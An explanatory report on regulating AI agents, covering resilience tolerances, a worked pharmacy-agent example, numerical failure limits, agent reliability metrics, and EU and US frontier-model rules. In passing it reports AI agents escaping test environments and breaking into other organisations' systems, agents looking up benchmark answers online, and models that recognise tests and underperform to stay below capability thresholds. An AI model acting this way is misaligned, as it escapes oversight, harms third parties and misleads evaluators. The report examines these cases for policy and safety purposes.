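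The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents show how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups. As a result, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, and it expects common technologies and providers to make firms more interconnected. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also examined what could happen if agents at different institutions responded to similar information, which might make markets more volatile.

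*New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, had already told the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders".

Regulators have responded by overseeing some suppliers directly. The EU designated 19 technology firms as critical to finance in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). The UK designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that these four must identify and manage risks to the services that UK finance depends on. They must also submit annual self-assessments, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*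 (2026).

The UK's critical third parties regime may not cover the AI models themselves. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Google and Microsoft supply AI models as well as cloud computing, but the first UK list included no company whose main business is developing AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Linklaters expects more designations. In the meantime, the FCA stresses that firms remain responsible for vetting their suppliers and planning for those suppliers' failure.

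### Setting tolerances for the pharmacy agent

Financial regulators do not oversee a pharmacy's orders, but the pharmacy could use the regulators' method. It would start by naming the service it provides, which is supplying each patient with the right medicine in time. If it named the agent instead, it might put all its effort into restoring the software while patients waited for insulin.

Some patients can wait much longer than others. The pharmacy might decide that urgent orders, such as insulin and antibiotics, can be at most one hour late, and that disruption to routine refills can last at most two ten-hour working days. It could then work out how long the agent may be down.

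Suppose 40 orders arrive every hour, six of them urgent, and staff can process 15 an hour by hand. If staff notice the outage and switch to manual work within the hour, they can keep up with the urgent orders for as long as necessary, but 25 routine orders an hour would go unprocessed. If the agent can handle 60 orders an hour once it is working again, it can clear the backlog at only 20 an hour, because new orders keep arriving.

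An outage of *x* hours therefore leaves a backlog of 25*x* orders, which takes 1.25*x* hours to clear:

total disruption = *x* + 1.25*x* = 2.25*x*

To keep the total under 20 working hours, the pharmacy has to restore the agent in just under nine. Its two-day tolerance therefore allows an outage less than half that long.

The result depends heavily on staffing. If the same orders arrived at the high-street shop on an evening when its only pharmacist could process five an hour, even the urgent ones would pile up. The shop would need a more robust agent, a second person on call or an agreement with another pharmacy, whatever tier the law assigned to the software.

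The pharmacy should tolerate almost no data loss. Restoring an hourly backup could erase changes to up to 40 orders, and one of those changes might be a doctor's decision to halve a dose because a patient's kidneys are failing. If the pharmacy kept a separate log of every change, with both the old and new values, staff could rebuild recent orders after a failure.

The fallback is a pharmacist working by hand from a copy of the orders that stays readable when the agent and the main database are down. Staff would have to practise the manual procedure, because 15 orders an hour is realistic only if they still know it. The pharmacy could add a second model, but that would help only if it did not fail at the same time as the first.

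These limits would all miss the most dangerous failure. If the agent doubled doses all night, the pharmacy would still meet its targets for outages and data loss, because the service would be running and no data would be missing. The pharmacy also needs to limit how many unchecked changes can reach patients. For dose changes, that limit should probably be zero, so a pharmacist would have to approve each one first. The agent could process simple refills with less supervision.

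### Lenient tolerances and opaque suppliers

The pharmacy that chooses these limits also has to pay to meet them, so it has a motive to be lenient, as supporters of legal tiers worry. Meeting a one-hour limit on urgent orders might require an extra pharmacist on every shift, while a one-day limit might require no extra staff. Patients could hardly switch pharmacies over a lenient limit, because pharmacies do not normally publish them. The owner might also find out how long recovery takes now and declare that tolerable.

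In finance, supervision corrects some of the leniency in the standards firms set for themselves. A supervisor who sees many firms' tolerances can ask why one bank allows itself three days to restore a service that others restore in four hours. The firm's board has to approve the tolerances, and a test can show that the firm would not meet them. Comparison is less useful when the whole industry is lenient, because no firm stands out.

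Many deployers outside finance have no equivalent supervisor. NIST does not inspect the organisations that use its framework, and an organisation can ignore the framework. Regulators and insurers could still give voluntary guidance some force. The consultancy KPMG thinks regulators may use NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which is also voluntary, as a benchmark for judging a firm's diligence on cybersecurity. Insurers could also ask to see a pharmacy's tolerances before covering it. But a benchmark for diligence mostly measures whether a firm followed a procedure, and a pharmacy can carefully document a tolerance that is far too loose.

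The other objection is that a deployer cannot inspect its supplier's model. NIST acknowledges that developers may not be open about how they measure risk, or may measure it differently from the organisation using the system. Fox and colleagues could not find out which versions of the three scribes they were testing. NIST suggests contracts that let customers evaluate a supplier's processes and require notice of serious incidents, but a provider with thousands of customers has little reason to negotiate with one pharmacy. DORA avoids this problem by making audit rights compulsory for important functions. The deployer's freedom to set its own standard is therefore most useful where a law obliges the supplier to cooperate.

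An auditor can check whether a provider tests its updates, keeps earlier versions and warns customers about changes. These checks give useful evidence about the provider, but they do not show how often the model will confuse two drugs with similar names in a particular pharmacy's orders.

The objection is much weaker for resilience than for robustness. A pharmacist can practise manual processing, restrict what the agent can change or restore an order from a log without knowing anything about the model, and the pharmacy can test all of these itself. To judge robustness, the pharmacy has to combine the provider's test results with its own, and both may be out of date after the next model update.

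## Numerical limits on failure, and whether a system can be shown to meet them

Neither the EU AI Act nor NIST's framework sets a maximum failure rate for a pharmacy agent. Both leave that choice to companies that have a reason to be lenient. A numerical limit would take the choice away from them. Outsiders could check whether a system meets the limit, buyers could use it to compare products, and it would leave less room for legal dispute than a word like "appropriate".

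Engineers who design aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have worked with numerical limits on failure for decades. The worse a failure would be, the rarer it has to be. The limit therefore depends on the harm, whatever the provider calls its product. A pharmacy agent sold as administrative software would still have to meet the limit for fatal failures.

### Limits in aviation and industry

US rules for large aircraft, in the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), rank failures by how often they are expected to happen. An "extremely remote" failure may happen a few times over the combined life of all aircraft of one type, while an "extremely improbable" failure is not expected to happen in that time.

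Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain how a numerical limit on catastrophic aircraft failures is derived. All the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. For none of those flights to have a catastrophic failure, the rate can be no higher than about one per billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Less serious failures can be more frequent. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European rules for some vertical take-off aircraft allow a minor failure once in a thousand flight hours and a catastrophic one once in a billion.

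The aviation limit depends on the amount of use as well as the harm, and the same reasoning applies to generative AI. The pharmacy with 40 orders an hour would handle 120,000 a year if it opened for 300 ten-hour days. If the aim is for the agent to cause no deaths there in ten years, fatal errors have to be rarer than one in 1.2 million orders. If a thousand such pharmacies use the agent and the same aim covers all of them, the limit becomes one in 1.2 billion.

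Outside aviation, the best-known limits come from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics or software. It has four "safety integrity levels" (SILs), which apply to individual safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The figures below are from Engineers Ireland's *safety integrity levels an overview of system design risk analysis*.

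| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

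The per-demand figures apply to functions that act only occasionally, and the hourly figures to functions that work often or continuously. Using the wrong column can easily make a system look safer than it is. A pharmacy agent that got one dose in 50,000 dangerously wrong would appear to meet SIL 4 on the per-demand figures. But at 40 orders an hour it would fail about 0.0008 times an hour, which is 80 times the limit even for SIL 1. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, accepts no claim of a rate below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour.

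Designers can also use the levels to decide how reliable a safeguard must be. Suppose the agent writes a dangerous dose in one order in 1,000, or 120 a year, and the pharmacy will accept one reaching a patient every ten years. A check on doses can then miss no more than one in 1,200 of the dangerous doses, which falls within SIL 3.

Someone still has to choose a limit such as "one every ten years", which can't be taken from a standard. Human performance is an obvious benchmark, but the public may want much better. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused even 320 deaths a year in Germany, a tenth of the country's road deaths.

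The standard ties each SIL to how rigorously the makers developed the system, as well as to a failure rate. IEC (2022), the standard's publisher, explains in a presentation that engineers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, and that the levels exist because of systematic failures, such as software errors and mistakes in the specification. A language model's wrong answers are mostly systematic in this sense, since no part has broken.

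### Measuring the reliability of agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper by Princeton researchers, draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to measure the reliability of AI agents. It divides reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome each time; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
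| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats and tool interfaces change; when users reword the request |
| Predictability | Calibration, or how well confidence matches success; discrimination, or whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures; the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule; severity of the violations that occur |

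The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file handling, and on 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The other 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks contain errors such as wrong answer keys.

Every agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, with randomness set to zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then reworded each request in five ways, adding typos and abbreviations. They also introduced faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls and changed details such as date formats and the names of database fields. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

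Over those two years, accuracy rose a lot, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy, but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability, where 1 is perfect. Most handled tool failures well, but many still made mistakes when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of doing the same task.

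Calibration has improved, but discrimination often has not. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5. A pharmacy could not rely on that agent's confidence to decide which orders a pharmacist should check.

The comparison between accuracy and reliability is less solid than the individual scores, because the two use different scales. A small rise in reliability, from 0.80 to 0.87, removes about a third of the remaining unreliability. In *New Paper*, an article on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that progress on reliability isn't necessarily slow just because accuracy is improving faster. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't believe this projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.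 The study also covers only two benchmarks and no model released since May 2026.

### Outcome consistency, and why safety is separate

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to what most people mean by reliability. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its score for that task is

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1. Four successes (*p* = 0.8) give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An even split would give 0. The researchers average these scores over all the tasks.

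Two agents can each succeed 60% of the time but have different scores. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest scores 1, and its deployer can keep it away from the tasks it can't do. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores about 0.04, and its deployer can't predict which tasks it will fail.

An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the metric means little without the agent's accuracy. The least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent that is right 79.1% of the time scores 0.81. Using only five runs also inflates the scores of erratic agents. An agent whose success depended on a coin toss would average about 0.2 instead of 0, because a short series of tosses is often lopsided. The formula was corrected after outside readers pointed out that the original version gave 0 to any task where the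 five outcomes were not identical.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has its own score, equal to 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that behaved perfectly in 99% of tasks and wiped the database in the other 1% would score 0.99 for safety, and averaging that with the other dimensions would make the problem even harder to see. The researchers therefore treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

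Keeping safety separate is sensible, but the safety score still multiplies probability by severity, which Kaplan and Garrick objected to in 1981. A regulator concerned about disasters would want the rate of the most severe violations reported by itself. The most severe violations were rare in the τ-bench tests. The most common were wrong charges and refunds, which is a concern for a pharmacy because a wrong dose is the same sort of mistake.

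### Limits that rise with autonomy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes that the more an agent does without human review, the more reliable it should have to be. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be a useful assistant, because a person catches the failures, but it would be unacceptable working alone. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent acting alone where the stakes are high needs to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before the unpredictability of its failures stops mattering. At a pharmacy with 120,000 orders a year, those rates would mean between 120 failures a year and about one.

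Under this proposal, the marketing system would get the most lenient limit because an employee edits every draft, and the pharmacy agent would get the strictest. Clinical notes would get some leniency because a clinician signs them, but how much would depend on how many errors the clinician catches. A clinician who caught nine in ten faulty notes would reduce the risk tenfold, the minimum for SIL 1. At the error rate Fox and colleagues found in their audit, about three in every hundred signed notes would still be faulty.

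Autonomy can't be the only factor in setting the limit, though. An agent that posts the canteen menu every morning without review is fully autonomous, but it doesn't need to be 99.999% accurate. It makes more sense to base the limit on the harm a failure could cause, then relax it according to how many errors a reviewer has been shown to catch.

### Right once, or right every time

Newer models do better, but they still look much less reliable when they have to be right repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

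Under a stricter measure, a model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four variants correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 86% by this measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when it had to be right every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied between attempts at the same question. On average, it had a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries, and a 97.5% chance of doing so all four times. Nearly all its failures were therefore on questions it got wrong every time. Asking again would not help, but a tester could find those questions and a deployer could plan around them. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions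 it got right only sometimes.

A correct answer to one wording was weak evidence that a model would answer another correctly. When one of the 12 best models failed any of the four variants in a group, it usually failed only one. Errors in reading images made up 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. A pharmacy whose agent reads scanned or handwritten prescriptions should probably test that ability separately.

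Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the 86% does not estimate how models do in ordinary work. It also does not show that people are more reliable, since volunteers working without calculators or other aids got 90.8% of the original questions right, and nobody tested whether they would be right every time.

### How many trials it takes to prove a limit

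Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs and the runs are independent. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To have a 95% chance of eight successes in a row, it would have to succeed in 99.4% of its runs.

Failures are often not independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have given it 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, because the errors were concentrated in a few questions. Anyone who wants to know how often an agent succeeds repeatedly should measure it directly.

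Showing that failures are rare takes far more trials. If a system fails at rate *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials that a system failing at rate *p* would pass them all by luck no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires *n* ≈ 3/*p*

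Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If one trial fails, the first limit takes about 4,700 trials in total.

The pharmacy with 400 orders a day could collect 3,000 trials in eight working days. Collecting 300,000 would take 750 working days, or two and a half years. If a pharmacist spent two minutes on each order, checking all 300,000 would take 10,000 hours.

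The same arithmetic shows how little some existing tests can establish. In Utah, Doctronic's physicians are due to check 1,250 requests in each group of medicines before the system works alone. Even if they found no errors, the error rate could be as high as one in 400. An agent with a perfect record on the 26 τ-bench tasks might fail at up to 11% of similar tasks. Running each task five times measures consistency but doesn't add new tasks.

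These figures also assume that the trials are a random sample of real use and that somebody can recognise a failure, and neither is easy to achieve. The error rate in the audit by Fox and colleagues depended heavily on the reviewer's standard, so a limit of 1% would mean little until everyone agreed on what counts as an error. Results can also be misleading if the test answers are online. Princeton University had to block websites that host the answers to the GAIA benchmark after finding that some agents had gone straight to them.

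Testing can't feasibly show that a system meets aviation's limit. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a billion hours is about 115,000 years, and testing for that long would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies of the system running at once. Regulators certify aircraft anyway, because engineers study the design closely enough to have good reason to believe it has no serious faults before testing starts.

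That prior confidence lets engineers predict much more from each hour of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that without it, *n* failure-free hours give only about an even chance of another *n*. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no faults, the same *n* hours support a prediction of about 10*n* more. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough for that year, and each year without failures would then support a prediction for the next.

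Bloomfield and Rushby consider this level of understanding infeasible for machine learning, because a model's behaviour comes from training and nobody can inspect its design in the same way. A regulator that applied aviation's numerical limit to a language model would be asking developers to meet it without the method that makes it achievable.

### Why the evidence expires

Pan and colleagues warn that evidence of reliability stops being valid when the model or its tools change. Statistically, this is because the 3,000 successful orders are a sample of one model's behaviour. An updated model may do just as well, but the sample contains no information about it. If the provider updates the model every three months, the pharmacy will process about 30,000 orders between updates, so it can never show a failure rate below about one in 10,000 by counting its own orders.

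Pan and colleagues recommend documenting each change so that testers can retest only what it affected. This works for a changed database connection, but it is much harder to know what retraining a model has affected.

A change in users can do the same damage even if the software stays the same. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous error in one in 10,000 orders for adults and one in 100 for children. If children account for 1% of orders, the overall rate is about one in 5,000. If a children's clinic then opens next door and raises that share to 30%, the overall rate becomes about one in 330, which is about fifteen times as high.

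A limit on failure therefore has to state which orders it applies to, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* acknowledges that this is a basic obstacle for agents. Engineers normally define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a given time under given conditions. For an agent that can meet any web page, tool or request, nobody has settled what the conditions are, how often each kind of request will come, or what counts as a failure. The paper describes its metrics as a working approach until these questions are settled.

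### Accelerated testing, narrower permissions and field monitoring

Pan and colleagues are more optimistic about adapting the older methods. They recommend accelerated testing, in which engineers concentrate on the conditions most likely to cause failure instead of waiting for them to occur. A tester can run more tasks in the same time, feed the system corrupted or misleading inputs, or degrade its environment by breaking tools and changing data formats.

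This can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose one order in 1,000 contains a misspelled drug name. A random sample of 3,000 orders would include about three such orders. If the tester instead writes 3,000 orders with realistic misspellings and the agent handles them all safely, the failure rate on such orders is probably below one in 1,000. Misspellings would then cause a dangerous error in fewer than one in a million orders overall. Showing this by random sampling would take 3 million trials.

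But the calculation needs a list of the dangerous conditions and an estimate of how common each one is. Misspellings are easy to think of, but it is harder to anticipate that an agent will confuse two patients because their orders arrived in the same second. A condition missing from the list won't be tested, even though it could cause many of the deaths. Stress test results are also hard to convert into ordinary failure rates. Engineers who heat a component to age it faster can often use a known relationship between temperature and wear, but there is no comparable law for how a language model responds to misleading text.

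Narrower permissions avoid part of this problem by making dangerous failures impossible or easy to block. Pan and colleagues want every action with outside effects to pass through an independent check that the agent cannot change. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly prefer to place little trust in the model and surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards.

If the agent writes a dangerous dose in fewer than one order in 1,000, and a separate program misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those doses, dangerous doses get through in fewer than one order in a million. Testing the two separately takes about 3,000 trials each. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the program does not tend to miss the same doses that the agent gets wrong, and Pan and colleagues warn against assuming this. Engineers can check a simple program line by line, which they cannot do with a model. However, such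 a program will still miss a normal dose ordered for the wrong patient.

Field monitoring gives evidence from real use if someone notices the failures and records how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars in California, whose operators had to report each time a car left autonomous mode. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo reported 224 such events and Zoox 58, but Waymo drove so much further that its rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, against 0.593 for Zoox. Cruise's reported rate fell by about 7% a month, while Waymo's apparent improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

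No equivalent record exists for AI agents. Registries of AI incidents record failures but not the number of tasks completed successfully, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Pan and colleagues accept that, until such data exist, controls on agents' memory and actions are good practice whose effect on failures in real use has not been measured. Their methods can therefore make a limit easier to meet, but cannot yet show that a general-purpose agent has met a very strict one.

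Numerical limits are still practical for common errors. A company could require that fewer than 1% of its marketing drafts contain false claims, and test this on about 300 of them. A clinic that saw 20 patients a day could check in three weeks whether a scribe met a 1% limit on wrong allergies and medicines, and repeat the check after each update. For fatal doses, the pharmacy should apply the numerical limit to the dose check, where testers and engineers have some chance of verifying it, and still require a pharmacist to approve any change of dose that the check cannot judge.

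## Minimum safeguards set by what a model can do

A dose check protects a pharmacy's patients from its AI agent's mistakes, but it doesn't stop someone elsewhere from using the same model to break into a hospital's computers. That person might be a customer of the marketing tool, which legal tiers would leave almost unregulated. A rule based on intended purpose wouldn't address this risk, because the tool is sold for advertising.

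The alternative is to attach some requirements to the model itself. Its provider would test how much the model could help with threats such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The more it could help, the stronger the safeguards it would need in every product that uses it. The provider can run these tests before release, when it cannot yet know what thousands of customers will do with the model.

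Safeguards in a shared model also tend to fail across several products at once. If a hacker finds a prompt that bypasses the model's safety training in the marketing tool, the same prompt will probably work in other products where users can write to the model freely. The provider can fix the weakness once, in the model. If it doesn't, every deployer has to discover the weakness and guard against it without being able to change the model.

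Safeguards based on capability can still vary with who has access. In June 2026, Anthropic launched two versions of one underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Hacker News (2026), Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of misuse and can block a request. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted in areas such as cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure.

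### The EU's duties for the most capable models

Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations over the EU AI Act (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk that comes from the abilities of the most capable models and could spread widely through the products built on them, harming public health, safety, rights or society as a whole.

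The main test is the computing power used in training. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations, which the European Commission can change. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the threshold does not depend on what customers use the model for. The provider of the model behind the marketing tool, the scribe and the pharmacy agent would have the same duties if all its customers used the model only to write advertisements.

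The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives these providers four duties:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- They must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.
- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

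Article 55 could also apply to some ordinary malfunctions, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads to someone's death. If a pharmacy agent gave a patient a fatal dose, the model's provider might have to report it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. It is voluntary, but providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that follows neither must satisfy the Commission in some other way. The code's safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself covers relatively little.

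Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The first test of these powers concerns agents that left their test environments during 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, and formal investigations could open in December (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the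 Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

Two arguments weigh against reading that exemption broadly. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. And under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company cannot use a related exception for purely internal processes if its model poses systemic risk. If the research exemption does cover tests of unreleased models, the EU's minimum safeguards begin only at release, too late to prevent damage an agent does during a test.

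### Three state laws on one template

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that share a core template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The definitions in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are almost identical. Both laws apply to "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall on "large" developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A clinic or pharmacy that only uses such a model has no duties under these laws.

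Computing power is only a rough guide to capability, because better training methods can make a small model as dangerous as an older, larger one. California's legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future. A state department must review the definitions every year.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors and how they protect the model from theft. When they release a new or "substantially modified" model, they must also publish its intended uses, any restrictions, and a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. This could warn a deployer about a major update, although the developer decides which changes are substantial enough to count.

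The laws also apply before release. Developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months.

The main differences are in reporting and audits. The Illinois deadline below comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a software distributor, and the date of the first audits comes from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Annual independent audit |
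|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Required from January 2028 |

In all three states the deadline is 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The laws leave the level of protection to the developers. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers do have to keep the commitments they make. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. The Illinois audits may not help much with that. The auditor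 checks compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), and a developer could comply fully with a weak framework.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

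If a pharmacy agent confused milligrams with micrograms and killed 60 people, that would probably not count, because an accidental overdose is neither murder nor assault. If an agent escaped from a test and broke into another company, that might not count either. If nobody was hurt and the damage was modest, the developer would probably have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

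### How developers raise their own safeguards

Most large developers had frameworks before any state required them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Typically, the developer names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, tests each new model, and requires stronger safeguards for any model that reaches the threshold.

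The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds. A model with "high" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development.

Developers can apply stronger safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous. In 2025, several companies did so because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced safety practices after finding that its forthcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, since showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one.

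Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove all the risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2 but used it heavily internally for coding and other work.

Anthropic went further in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Some launches slipped as a result, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Separately, Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models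 by at least six weeks.

The pause is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost to keep its safeguards in step with its models, but weaker evidence that voluntary frameworks are enough. Anthropic has given outside evaluators "employee-like access", but it set the standard for the classifiers and can lift the pause when it chooses. Its competitors can keep releasing models in the meantime. Amodei (2026) himself calls for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he suggests the option of blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

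Thresholds, whether voluntary or compulsory, are only as reliable as the tests behind them. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that performs worse in a test than it could when used by a hacker may stay below the threshold and never get the stronger safeguards.

### Ordinary malfunctions and harmless uses

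Many harmful failures involve no dangerous capability. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An AI medical scribe that invents an aspirin allergy is a more serious case, and a misuse classifier would not be expected to stop it because the error involves no misuse.

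A less capable model may make more of these mistakes. If a clinic switched to a small, cheap model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, its notes might get worse while the model's provider fell outside both Article 55 and the state laws.

Capability-based rules also do little for a deployer whose system is down or whose data is lost, because they set no recovery time or recovery point. Article 55's cybersecurity duty protects the model from attackers, but leaves a pharmacy that uses the model to protect its own order history.

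Controls on a model can cause an outage. The Hacker News reports that, days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend it. An order like that affects every product built on the model, however harmless. A pharmacy whose agent used the model and a company that only wrote advertisements with it would both need a fallback the same day.

Misuse filters cause smaller but more regular disruption. If a filter wrongly blocked one harmless request in 2,000, a pharmacy with 120,000 orders a year would have 60 blocked and staff would have to process them by hand. These might well include orders for opioids and chemotherapy drugs, because questions about their doses can resemble questions about poisons.

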